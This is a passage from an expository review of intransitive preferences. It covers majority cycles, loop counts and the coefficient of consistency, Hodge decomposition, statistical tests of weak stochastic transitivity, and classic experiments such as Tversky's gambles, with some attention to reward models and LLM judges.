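| A over B, B over C, C over A (loop) | 0 | 66 |
| B over A, C over B, A over C (reverse loop) | 0 | 34 |
| **Share choosing A over B** | 66% | 66% |
| **Share choosing B over C** | 67% | 66% |
| **Share choosing A over C** | 33% | 34% |

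Person 1 is transitive in every block, and Person 2 is cyclic in every block. But their overall percentages are almost identical, and both satisfy the triangle inequality, with values of 1.00 and 0.98. Passing the test therefore shows only that a mixture of rankings could have produced the percentages. Birnbaum concludes that researchers should look at the whole pattern of choices within each block.

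Regenwetter and colleagues had considered modeling whole patterns of answers but rejected it as impractical. Five items make ten pairs, and the answers to ten pairs can form 1,024 patterns. A model of the patterns has 1,023 free probabilities to estimate, and most patterns would never occur in an experiment of realistic size. If all the choices are independent, there are only ten probabilities to estimate. To make independence more plausible, the researchers put unrelated choices between the ones that mattered, so that participants wouldn't remember their earlier answers.

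Independence here means the person draws a new ranking for every choice, even within a block. A transitive person can then give cyclic answers, because the three choices in a block may come from three different rankings. But Birnbaum calculates that a given loop can appear in at most 8/27 of blocks, or about 30%. Person 2 gave the loop in 66% of blocks, far more than that, so the cycle would be visible in the patterns even if it were not in the percentages.

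Birnbaum's own model assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed within a block, apart from independent errors in the answers, but may change between blocks. He tested the assumption that each choice comes from a fresh, independent draw, using data from the 2011 experiment, in which 18 people made every choice 20 times. Under that assumption, two rounds close together in time should be no more alike than two rounds far apart. For 15 of the 18 people, agreement fell as the time between rounds grew, which suggests that preferences drifted during the experiment.

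Birnbaum published further tests of independence in 2012. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) objected in *Birnbaum's (2012) statistical tests of independence have unknown Type-I error rates* that nobody knew how often those tests would give a false alarm. *Intransitive preferences or choice errors*, a reply to a 2020 paper by Birnbaum, describes the choice of method as still contested.

Birnbaum's example holds however that argument ends, because two very different people can, as a matter of arithmetic, have nearly the same preference matrix. But looking at patterns requires several answers from the same rater. If each rater judges only one pair, the data can't distinguish a population of consistent raters who disagree from a population of raters with cyclic preferences.

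### A cycle within one chooser

Some choosers really are cyclic, and they can get there by a sensible-looking rule. Suppose a rater compares answers on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and always picks the one that is better on more of the three. The rater gives these scores, where 3 is best:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **B** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

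A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. This is Condorcet's paradox again, with attributes in place of voters, but here a single rater makes these cyclic choices every time, with stable standards and no mistakes. All three probabilities in the cycle are 1, so they sum to 3, more than any mixture of rankings allows. Each attribute gives a consistent ranking of the answers, but the rater has no consistent overall ordering.

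The loop arises because the rater counts how many attributes each answer wins and ignores the margins. If the rater added up the scores instead, all three answers would get 6 and tie. Adding would give a ranking for any other scores too, because totals are numbers and can be put in order.

Makhijani and Ugander build a statistical model on the counting rule. Each item has a score on every attribute, random noise affects each comparison of scores, and the item ahead on most attributes wins. They show that three attributes are enough to produce loops of any length and strength, and to match any set of probabilities for three items.

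Noise can make this kind of cycle look like one produced by a mixture of rankings. If the rater in the example misjudges each attribute 10% of the time, independently, every majority in the cycle falls from 100% to 83%, which is still too large for a mixture of rankings. If the error rate is 25%, the majorities fall to 66%, which satisfies the triangle inequality and almost matches the majorities from Condorcet's three groups. A strong cycle is therefore evidence of something like the counting rule, but a weaker one could come from either that kind of rule or a mixture of rankings.

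### How likely cycles are when rankings are random

Condorcet's example needs three groups with particular rankings. Liu and colleagues ask how often a majority cycle would arise if raters' rankings were random instead. They start with three responses, which raters can rank in six ways, and simulate different divisions of the population among those six rankings. About 6% of the divisions produce a cycle. The simulation treats every division as equally likely, and the 6% isn't an estimate from real raters.

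With more responses, cycles become far more common. In their main theorem on cycles, Liu and colleagues assume that each rater independently picks one of the possible rankings, all equally likely. If there are at least three raters and n responses, with n at least three, the probability of at least one majority cycle is at least

1 − c₁ exp(−c₂ n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability thus approaches 1 exponentially as n grows. Liu and colleagues don't give values for the constants, so the theorem gives no figure for, say, ten responses.

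The probability of a cycle grows quickly with the number of responses because there are more sets of three that could contain one. Three raters can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, of which 12 produce a cycle. If all rankings are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is therefore one in 18. Suppose the same raters rank 99 responses, which can be divided into 33 separate sets of three. Under the same assumption, the orders within these sets are independent, so the probability that none of them contains a cycle is (17/18)³³, or about 0.15. The chance of a cycle somewhere is therefore at least 84%, and in fact higher, because 99 responses contain more than 150,000 sets of three.

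Assuming that all rankings are equally likely means that raters are as likely to put an incoherent answer first as a correct one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption "can be unrealistic in practice" and extend the theorem to a model in which some responses are more popular. Each response has a positive weight. A rater draws a first choice with probabilities proportional to the weights, then draws a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits, the probability of a cycle still approaches 1 exponentially, but the constants now depend on the limits and on the number of raters.

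The number of raters matters because these cycles arise from sampling. In this model, the probability that a rater ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of A's and B's weights. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the logarithms of the weights as scores, so the population of raters has no majority cycles. If the weights are all different, the cycles among a given set of responses disappear as more raters are added. If the weights are equal, every pair is tied in the population, and the majorities in a sample depend only on which raters took part.

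The meaning of the theorem depends on whose preferences a developer wants to represent. If it is only the people who ranked the responses, a cycle in their majority preferences is real, and no reward model can agree with all of those majorities. If those people are a sample from a larger population, the cycle may be only sampling error.

Real raters also tend to agree more than random ones. Birnbaum reports on 183 people who chose between five gambles and gave nearly the same answers when asked again. Of these, 141 (77%) had the same ranking, and another 17 had the reverse. If all 120 possible rankings were equally likely, each would account for less than 1% of people. When more than half of the raters share a ranking, the majority choice in every pair matches it, so a cycle is impossible. Raters may agree less about answers from language models than about gambles, particularly when the answers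 are close in quality, but they are unlikely to be nearly as divided as the theorem assumes.

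## How to tell a violation from noise

When each pair is judged only once, the answers often form circular triads by chance, even if the underlying probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. A count of circular triads therefore means little without an estimate of how many to expect by chance.

### How many loops chance produces

If a rater tosses a fair coin for every pair, a quarter of all triads will be circular on average. The three pairs in a triad can come out in eight equally likely ways, and two of those are circular (A over B, B over C, C over A, and the reverse).

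Now suppose there is a true order A, B, C, and the higher item wins every comparison with the same probability p. This satisfies the strong condition whenever p is at least one half. If each pair gets one independent answer, the loop A over B, B over C, C over A takes two expected results and one upset, so its probability is p²(1 − p). The reverse loop takes one expected result and two upsets, so its probability is p(1 − p)². Together they come to

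p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

At p = 0.9 this is 9%. At p = 0.6 it is 24%, almost as many loops as coin tosses give.

A real majority cycle with margins this small looks much the same. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, then 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 28% of triads are circular. It would take about 900 independent triads to have a good chance of telling 28% from 24%. Asking about the same pairs repeatedly works much better. The table shows how often the winners form a loop when the winner of a pair is the item with more wins:

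| Answers per pair | A beats C 60% of the time (transitive) | C beats A 60% of the time (cycle) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 28% |
| 25 | 13% | 61% |
| 101 | 2% | 94% |

With single independent answers, 25% is also a dividing line. Coin tosses would produce loops 25% of the time, and the majorities in a majority cycle make loops more common, so three items in such a cycle form loops at least 25% of the time. Three items that satisfy the moderate condition form loops at most 25% of the time. To see why, let m be the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C). Loops become rarer as p(A,C) rises, so they are most common when p(A,C) equals m, the lowest value the condition allows. The rate is then m(1 − m), which is never more than a quarter. Items that satisfy only the weak condition can have a loop rate above or below 25%. If A always beats B, B always beats C, and A beats C 51% of the time, 49% of triads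 are loops.

This holds for one set of three items, but an average over many sets can hide a cycle. Twenty items form 1,140 sets of three, so a few real cycles would barely change the overall rate.

Biologists use the same baseline. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, a study of a small tropical fish, counts the females' choices as transitive if significantly more than six eighths of their triads are transitive. This rules out random choice, but each female judges all three males, so it tests individual fish and would miss a Condorcet cycle in the population.

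A numerical index of intransitivity also needs a baseline. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), commenting on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, objected that an index used in that brain study was not based on a model of choice. They reclassified the participants using the weak condition and the mixture of rankings, both of which place specific constraints on the choice probabilities.

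### The coefficient of consistency

In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a measure that puts the number of loops in a tournament on a scale from 0 to 1. A tournament is a set of results with one winner for every pair of items. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend the measure for checking language models that help decide who gets housing or emergency care first.

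The number of loops follows from how many comparisons each item won. In a set of three without a loop, exactly one item beats the other two, while in a loop no item does. An item with w wins beats both of the others in w(w − 1)/2 sets of three. Adding this up over all items gives the number of sets without a loop, and the remaining sets are loops:

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2.

The largest possible number of loops is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. The coefficient of consistency is

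ζ = 1 − T / (largest possible T),

so it is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 when there are as many loops as possible.

Take five answers with these results:

- A beats B, C and D.
- B beats C, D and E.
- C beats D and E.
- D beats E.
- E beats A.

The five items have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, so the sum is 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7. Subtracting this from the ten sets of three leaves three loops. The maximum for five items is 5 × 24/24 = 5, so ζ = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

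This score is low for a tournament that would be a perfect ranking, with a ζ of 1, if A had beaten E. Coin tosses would produce 2.5 loops on average and a mean ζ of 0.5, which is higher than this rater's score. If the only upset had been C beating A, there would be one loop and ζ would be 0.8.

The baseline also changes with the number of items. If every choice is a coin toss, the mean ζ is 3/(n + 1) when n is odd and 3/(n + 2) when n is even, which is 0.5 for five items and 0.03 for a hundred. A score of 0.4 is therefore consistent with chance for five items but far above it for a hundred. However, raters who satisfy the strong condition can score very low. If the higher-ranked item wins each comparison with probability 0.6, ζ approaches 1 − 4 × 0.24 = 0.04 as the number of items grows. With a probability of 0.9, it approaches 0.64.

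Pokharel and colleagues also use the loop rate, which they define as the share of all sets of three items (triples) that form a loop. Their equation for it mistakenly divides the number of loops by the number of pairs instead of the number of triples, which their next equation uses. With five items, there are 10 of each, so the mistake makes no difference. With 20 items, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Choices made by coin toss would average 285 loops, which by their equation is a loop rate of 150%.

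If a random selection of pairs is missing, the loop rate among the complete triples is still an unbiased estimate of the overall rate. When half the pairs are missing, about one triple in eight is complete.

A high coefficient doesn't guarantee a stable ordering. Pokharel and colleagues give the example of a procedure that draws a ranking at random and then uses it to answer every comparison. Its coefficient is 1 on every run, but the rankings from two runs are unrelated. They therefore recommend repeating the whole procedure and comparing the rankings as well.

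### Splitting the margins into a ranking and a cycle

A loop count treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% majority. The Hodge decomposition uses the margins, splitting them into a part that fits a ranking and a cyclic part.

It can be applied to log-odds. Write X(A,B) for the logarithm of p(A,B)/p(B,A), which is positive if A usually wins and is exactly the score difference under the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose X(A,B) is 1.0, X(B,C) is 0.8 and X(A,C) is 0.6, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.73, 0.69 and 0.65. Going around the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives

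X(A,B) + X(B,C) + X(C,A) = 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.2.

Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, call this sum the curl. If each X were a difference between two scores, every score would appear once with a plus and once with a minus, and the curl would be zero. (A curl of zero is Luce's product rule for the Bradley-Terry model, written in logarithms.) With three items, the cyclic part is a third of the curl on each pair, and subtracting it leaves the ranking part:

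| | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Log-odds** | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| **Ranking part** | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| **Cyclic part** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The ranking part adds up to zero, so scores can reproduce it. A gets 0.53, B gets −0.07 and C gets −0.47. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the sum of squares of the original log-odds (1.52 + 0.48 = 2.00). The cyclic part accounts for 24% of that total.

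This example has no majority cycle, since A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. To see how large the cyclic part can be before each condition fails, keep the ranking part and replace 0.4 with c. The log-odds are then 0.6 + c for A over B, 0.4 + c for B over C and 1.0 − c for A over C:

- The Bradley-Terry model requires c to be 0.
- The strong condition allows c up to 0.2, where A over C equals A over B.
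- The moderate condition allows c up to 0.3, where A over C equals B over C.
- The weak condition allows any c below 1.0.

With c at 0.4, the example fails the strong and moderate conditions but satisfies the weak one by a wide margin. A cyclic part is therefore evidence against score-difference models, but only a large one creates a majority cycle.

With more items, each set of three has its own curl. The ranking and cyclic parts still account for everything if the data cover every pair. If some pairs are missing, there can be a third part. For example, if raters compare only A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A, their preferences may form a cycle through all four items even though no three items have all been compared with one another.

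In real data the estimated cyclic part is almost never exactly zero, so we need to test whether it is larger than noise would make it. Singh and Davidov (2026) developed such a test in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*. It finds the best-fitting scores, then adds up the squared gaps between each pair's average result and its score difference, weighted by the number of comparisons. A large total is evidence of a cyclic part. The test is mainly for comparisons with a measured margin, such as points in a game, but the paper also discusses win-loss data.

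They compared the new test with one based on Kendall and Babington Smith's loop count. In their simulation, each pair of 30 items was compared ten times, and only four items were involved in cyclic preferences. The new test detected the violation in 82% of runs, and a version of the loop count that used the margins detected it in 50%. The original loop count detected it in 8%, hardly more than the 5% expected from false alarms. A test of this kind works only if the compared pairs form loops. If the only comparisons are A with B and B with C, scores fit the results perfectly whatever the preferences are.

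With three items and win-loss data, you can do a rough test by hand. Suppose A beats B in 73 of 100 comparisons, B beats C in 69, and A beats C in 65. The estimated curl is 1.18. Its standard error is 0.38, the square root of the sum of one over each number of wins and losses (1/73 + 1/27 and so on). The curl is about three standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence against the Bradley-Terry model.

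Singh and Davidov also applied their test to nine seasons of NBA basketball. It rejected the score-difference model in all nine, with a p-value below 0.001 in eight. They then named 12 of the league's 30 teams as responsible for the 2023–24 violation. The list of teams is weaker evidence because it comes from loops in head-to-head win rates, with ties counting toward a loop. NBA teams play each other only two to four times a season, so chance alone would produce many such loops.

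### Tests that assume transitivity

The usual test of the weak condition is a likelihood-ratio test that Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne published in 1985, which takes the condition as the null hypothesis. It finds the choice probabilities that make the data most likely, first without requiring the condition and then requiring it, and compares the two fits. If the observed majorities form a ranking, the two fits are identical and the test doesn't reject the condition. Because the condition consists of inequalities, the usual chi-square thresholds don't apply.

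If the observed majorities among three items form a loop, reversing the narrowest one is enough to restore a ranking. In practice, the loop is therefore convincing only if each majority passes a one-sided test on its own. If each item beats the next in 60 of 100 comparisons, all three majorities pass at the 5% level, because a fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses only 2.8% of the time.

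The weakness of this approach is that a small study will rarely lead to rejecting transitivity even when it is false, so finding no significant violation may mean only that the study was too small. Suppose three options form a majority cycle, with every majority at 60%. With 20 answers per pair, a majority needs at least 15 wins to pass, and the chance of that is 12.6%. Transitivity is rejected only if all three majorities pass, and the chance of that is 0.126³, or 0.2%. With 100 answers per pair, a majority needs 59 wins, and the chance that all three pass is still only 24%.

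With more items there are more loops to test, and some will pass the test for a violation by chance. A researcher who tests each loop separately therefore has to set a stricter threshold.

### Tests that assume a violation

A test can support transitivity only if its null hypothesis is that transitivity fails. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, September 2026) presents such a test for the weak condition. Rejecting the null is positive evidence that some ranking of the items agrees with the majority preference in every pair.

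The test statistic measures how far the data are from the nearest violation. It assumes n comparisons for every pair. For three items, write down the observed shares around the loop, which are A's share against B, B's against C, and C's against A. For the loop to be real, all three probabilities would have to be at least one half, so every share below one half counts against it. A share of x contributes

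D(x) = 2n [x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2(1 − x))],

which is zero at one half and grows as x moves away. Adding up D for the shares below one half gives the evidence against the loop, and adding it up for the shares above one half gives the evidence against the reverse loop. The statistic is the smaller of the two sums. With more than three items, it is the smallest value for any set of three.

The test rejects the null hypothesis if the statistic exceeds 2.95 at the 10% level, 4.23 at the 5% level or 7.29 at the 1% level.

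Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 60 of 100 comparisons. Around the loop the shares are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Only C's share against A is below one half, and it contributes

200 × (0.4 ln 0.8 + 0.6 ln 1.2) = 4.03.

The two shares above one half contribute twice as much, so the statistic is 4.03. This is below 4.23, so these data do not establish transitivity at the 5% level, even though every majority favors the same order. With 110 comparisons per pair and the same percentages, the statistic would be 4.43, which is enough to establish it. If all the true probabilities are 0.6, a study with 100 comparisons per pair will establish transitivity less than half the time.

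Real preferences are often more lopsided. In the example with 73, 69 and 65 wins, the statistic is 9.1, which is enough to establish weak stochastic transitivity at the 1% level. The same data were strong evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. Both results can hold because weak stochastic transitivity depends only on the direction of the majorities, while the Bradley-Terry model also restricts their size.

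The threshold comes from the case in which a false claim of transitivity is most likely. In that case, A has an even chance of beating B, B has an even chance of beating C, and C always beats A. This violates the weak condition, which also applies when the chances are exactly even. But the data will look transitive if B happens to beat A more often than it loses, or if C does the same against B. Because chance can hide the violation in two ways, the threshold has to be higher than for a single pair.

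Toyoda proves that the threshold does not depend on the number of items. Every set of three has to pass, so adding items can't make a false claim of transitivity more likely. It does make a true claim harder to establish. The test also needs the same number of comparisons for every pair, which leaderboard votes don't provide, and Toyoda leaves uneven data and the stronger conditions to future work. (A test for shortfalls from the strong condition comes up later, with language models' choices.)

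*On testing transitivity in online preference learning* (Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2021) presents a test that collects comparisons one at a time and stops when it has enough evidence. The test controls both kinds of error, so it can either establish weak stochastic transitivity or refute it. The basic version keeps comparing each pair until it is clear which item wins more often, then checks whether the results form a loop. An improved version skips comparisons that can't affect the conclusion. For example, if B beats both A and C, the result between A and C can't create a loop among the three.

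The error guarantee holds only if every probability differs from one half by more than a fixed distance h, which the user must choose in advance. A smaller h requires more comparisons. For three items and a 5% error rate, the simplest stopping rule takes 1,280 comparisons per pair if h is 0.04 and more than 20,000 if h is 0.01. More flexible rules can stop sooner when one item is clearly ahead, but near-ties still take many comparisons.

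Toyoda simulated a case where the assumption is false, with two exact ties and C always beating A. Haddenhorst and colleagues' test wrongly classified the data as transitive far more often than the intended 5%, and the error became more frequent with more comparisons. Toyoda's test stayed close to 5%. When the assumption held, neither test was always better. Haddenhorst and colleagues' test was generally more likely to identify transitive preferences when the true majorities were 55%, and Toyoda's needed fewer comparisons when they were 65%. Two good answers to the same prompt may well be almost tied, and then nobody can know beforehand that the assumption holds.

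The moderate and strong conditions are even harder to test this way. Haddenhorst and colleagues prove that no sequential test with guaranteed error rates can keep the expected number of comparisons finite in every case. Assuming that the probabilities stay away from one half doesn't help, because these conditions compare probabilities with each other. For example, if p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(A,C) are all exactly 0.7, the strong condition holds. It would fail if p(A,C) were slightly lower, and no fixed number of comparisons can rule that out.

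Bayesian methods don't require choosing a null hypothesis. Okahara and colleagues' model estimates the probability that the data come from preferences that satisfy the weak, moderate or strong condition. The result depends partly on the model's prior for cyclic preferences, which matters most when there are few comparisons.

### Errors and changes of mind

All of these tests concern the probabilities for separate pairs, so they can't show whether a split between A and B comes from mistakes or from changing preferences. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) fully describes the true-and-error model, which separates the two by having people answer the same question twice in a short session. The model assumes that true preferences change only between sessions, so if the two answers differ, at least one must be a mistake.

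Suppose someone truly prefers A in a share q of sessions and gives the wrong answer with probability e, independently each time. The two answers differ when exactly one is a mistake, so the chance of a reversal is

e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e),

whatever q is. If 18% of repeated questions produce a reversal, e is 0.1. The overall share of answers for A is q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e, and once e is known, this gives q.

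For example, two people each choose A in 66% of their answers, so a preference matrix would show 0.66 for both. The first reverses 18% of the time, so e is 0.1 and q is 0.56/0.8 = 0.7. That person truly prefers A in 70% of sessions and B in the others. The second reverses 45% of the time, so e is 0.34 and q is 1. That person always prefers A but often chooses B by mistake.

With three pairs, there are eight possible patterns of true preferences, six transitive and two circular. Asking about each pair twice gives 64 possible combinations of answers. The model uses the frequency of each combination to estimate an error rate for each pair and the share of sessions in which each pattern was the true one. Transitivity means that both circular patterns have a share of zero. Birnbaum tests this by fitting the model with and without that restriction and checking whether the restriction makes the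 fit significantly worse.

Repeating the comparisons helps because mistakes rarely produce the same loop twice. Someone whose true order is always A, B, C and who errs 10% of the time on each pair will produce a loop in 9% of rounds, but the same loop in both rounds of a session less than 1% of the time. Someone who never made mistakes but had a truly circular preference in 9% of sessions would produce the same loop in both rounds of all those sessions.

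Mistakes alone can also make one direction of the loop much more common than the other. In the model, the person with a fixed order and 10% errors produces one loop in 8.1% of rounds and its reverse in 0.9%. So a large difference between the two directions, which some researchers took as evidence of circular preferences, can arise without them.

These conclusions depend on the model's assumptions. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, they will reverse themselves less often and the estimated error rate will be too low. Birnbaum therefore mixes the repeated questions with many others. If preferences change within a session, some real changes will count as errors. Birnbaum reports simulations in which the test of transitivity still gave the right answer when preferences changed within a session or errors were not independent, although the model fitted badly.

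The method also needs each person to judge the same pair more than once, and many studies don't collect such data. Most leaderboard votes, for example, give only one answer per person and pair, so there are no reversals to count. Even with repeated answers, the number of combinations grows so fast with the number of items that researchers have to use few items. Birnbaum's own experiment, on choices between gambles, used sets of three.

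The true-and-error model adds less when a judge model answers each question afresh under fixed conditions. The judge's repeated answers are then independent draws from the same probabilities, like those of the person who reversed 45% of the time. Under the true-and-error model, the majority choice on each pair would therefore count as the true preference and every other answer as an error. Testing transitivity then means checking whether the majority choices contain a cycle, which is already the test for weak stochastic transitivity.

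## Experiments on human choice

Psychologists have looked for loops in people's preferences since the 1950s, mostly with options simple enough to describe in a few numbers or words. In a study from 1954, Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time:

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | very intelligent | plain | well off |
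| **B** | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| **C** | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

A beats B on two of the three qualities, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so anyone who chooses by counting qualities, like the rater described earlier, will choose in a loop. Seventeen students chose in this loop, and none chose in the reverse loop. The group's majorities formed the same loop (39 to 23, 57 to 5 and 33 to 29), but the 33 to 29 majority is narrow enough to be chance. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) lists May's study among those that found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. Each student judged each pair only once, so May couldn't tell how many of the 17 would have made the same loop again.

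### Tversky's gambles

Tversky wanted to know whether he could produce loops reliably, not how common they are. He used five gambles, each of which paid a prize or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| **b** | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| **c** | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| **d** | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| **e** | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

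Tversky printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which grows by 15 degrees with each step down the table. He expected some people to ignore such a small difference and take the bigger prize, but to notice the difference between gambles further apart in the table and take the better chance.

This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder. The chooser first compares the options on the most important attribute, here the chance of winning, and takes the better one if they differ by more than some threshold. Otherwise the chooser takes the option that is better on the next attribute, here the prize. Suppose the threshold is 2/24. Gambles a and c differ by exactly 2/24, which is not above the threshold, so the chooser takes a for its bigger prize. The chooser takes c over e for the same reason. But a and e differ by 4/24, so the chooser takes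 e over a for its higher chance of winning. The choices form a loop even though the chooser follows one rule and makes no mistakes.

To find people who might choose this way, Tversky invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session. They judged the four pairs of neighboring gambles, and the pair a and e, three times each. He kept the eight who usually chose the gamble with the bigger prize in at least three of the neighboring pairs, and the one with the better chance of winning between a and e. They came back for five weekly sessions and judged each of the ten pairs 20 times in all, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. After each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

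Participant 1 chose the row gamble over the column gamble at these rates:

| | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| **b** | – | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| **c** | – | – | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| **d** | – | – | – | 0.85 |

The preference for the bigger prize weakens as the options get further apart and then reverses, so that a beats b, b beats d, and d beats a. Tversky reported violations of weak stochastic transitivity for six of the eight participants, and almost all the violations occurred where the rule predicted. In an interview afterward, one participant described the rule almost exactly but doubted that it could make his choices intransitive.

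Because Tversky selected the participants, six out of eight doesn't estimate how common loops are, although selection doesn't invalidate a loop that someone then repeats over five weeks. The choice of gambles also mattered. Tversky gave 36 other students a single session with three sets of gambles, and 13 of them met his selection criterion with the original set. Only 6 met it when he doubled the steps in probability, and 8 when he made the steps in prize smaller.

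Tversky's second experiment used imaginary college applicants with percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. After a preliminary session with 36 students, he kept 15, estimated how large a difference in intellectual ability had to be to decide each student's choice, and built new profiles around that threshold. Each student judged each pair three times. Their majority choices formed a loop in 30.7% of the sets of three applicants. Tversky calculated that noise would produce loops in 19.9% of the sets if weak stochastic transitivity held, while the lexicographic semiorder predicted 30.2%.

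### Forty years of re-analysis

Tversky's significance test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of the eight gamblers. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne showed that he had used the wrong thresholds and that, with the right ones, the violation was significant for only one gambler. Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later studies that still credited Tversky with demonstrating violations of transitivity or of rational choice. Iverson and Falmagne's count of one may be too low, since Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, find three significant violations with more accurate methods.

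Regenwetter and colleagues instead used the triangle inequality to test whether a mixture of rankings could have produced the choices. Participant 3 clearly failed, choosing a over d 60% of the time, d over e every time, and a over e only 25% of the time. This gives 0.60 + 1.00 − 0.25 = 1.35, well above the limit of 1. Participant 1 exceeded the limit in six places, but never by more than 0.15, and with 20 answers per pair, chance could explain all six (p = 0.34). Six of the eight participants exceeded the limit at least once, but only participant 3 did so significantly, and participant 6 was borderline.

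The same researchers re-analyzed 107 sets of choices that others had pooled across people, including May's. Twelve violated the limits of the mixture model, four of them significantly, but 107 tests at the 5% level could produce about five false positives. Pooled data are also poor at detecting individuals with cyclic preferences. May's figures exceed the limit only slightly, at 1.08, even though more than a quarter of his students made cyclic choices.

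For their own experiment, Regenwetter and colleagues recruited 18 students at the University of Illinois without preselection. Each student made 20 choices for every pair in three sets of five gambles. The first set was Tversky's gambles adjusted to 2007 prices, the second had gambles with equal average winnings, and the third offered prizes such as coffees and movie rentals. Of the 54 data sets, 18 violated the limits of the mixture model, but only two violations were statistically significant, and both came from the same student.

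Counting loops would have singled out different people. That student's two sets of choices contained 29 and 46 loops, out of 200 groups of three choices each, but twelve sets without a significant violation contained more than 29.

This result is good evidence against large, common violations but weaker evidence against small ones. In simulations, the test detected 77% of violations that the researchers drew at random from all possible choice probabilities, and many of those were far more extreme than anything in Tversky's data. The test also uses only the percentages for separate pairs, so it can miss loops, as in Birnbaum's example of two people.

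Even when a transitive model fits the percentages, an intransitive one may fit them too. Ranyard and colleagues studied Tversky's data and four replications with a model in which the appeal of the bigger prize falls steadily with the distance between the gambles. For participant 1, their estimates amount to

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2.52 − 0.98k))),

where p is the probability of choosing the bigger prize and k is the number of steps between the gambles. This gives 82% for one step, 64% for two, 40% for three and 20% for four. Because the preference reverses between two and three steps, the model implies a majority cycle. Versions of the model that imply a cycle fit six of Tversky's eight participants well. For five of those six, Iverson and Falmagne had found that the weak condition fits acceptably too. Twenty answers per pair are simply too few to choose between the two accounts by asking whether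 each one fits.

Bayes factors compare how well two models predict the same data, without treating either as the default. Ranyard and colleagues summarize earlier analyses that used them to compare each transitive model with one that allows any choice probabilities. The evidence was strong against the weak condition for six of Tversky's eight participants and against a mixture of rankings for three. In the four replications, it was strong against the weak condition for over 20% of participants and against a mixture of rankings for about a quarter.

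The lexicographic semiorder may not explain these loops, since Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fit any version of it. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, had tested the rule on choices like Tversky's with 1,405 people in total. Birnbaum reports that very few of them violated transitivity systematically, and that those few also broke the rule's basic prediction that people disregard any attribute on which the options are equal. For example, suppose one gamble pays $95 or $5 and another pays $55 or $20, with the same chance of the larger prize in both. The rule predicts the same choice whether that chance is 95% or 10%, but these people chose differently in the two cases.

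In contrast, a 2019 experiment by Davis-Stober and colleagues found that some form of lexicographic semiorder best described about half of the participants, who were tested on Tversky's design both sober and under the influence of alcohol. Birnbaum objects that this analysis, too, used only the percentages for each pair.

### Choosing the likelier winner

In 2018, David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna published a design aimed at a different rule, which is to choose the option more likely to give the better outcome. Each of their gambles has three equally likely prizes, as in this set (in pounds):

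| | Prize 1 | Prize 2 | Prize 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| **Y** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Z** | 27 | 5 | 5 |

X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, and Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3. Z pays more than X whenever Z pays 27, and also when Z pays 5 and X pays 3, which gives a total probability of 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9. Anyone who always picks the option more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Efron's dice form a cycle for the same reason.

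One hundred people judged 11 such sets, making each choice twice. Butler and Pogrebna found some loops in the predicted direction but more in the reverse. In a 2020 re-analysis, Birnbaum applied the true-and-error model, which uses the repeated answers to separate mistakes from real preferences. He estimated that 11% of preference patterns were the predicted loop and about 18% were the reverse, and he found significant violations of transitivity in four of the 11 sets. Regret theory can explain the reverse loop because it gives extra weight to large differences between outcomes, but the likelier-winner rule cannot.

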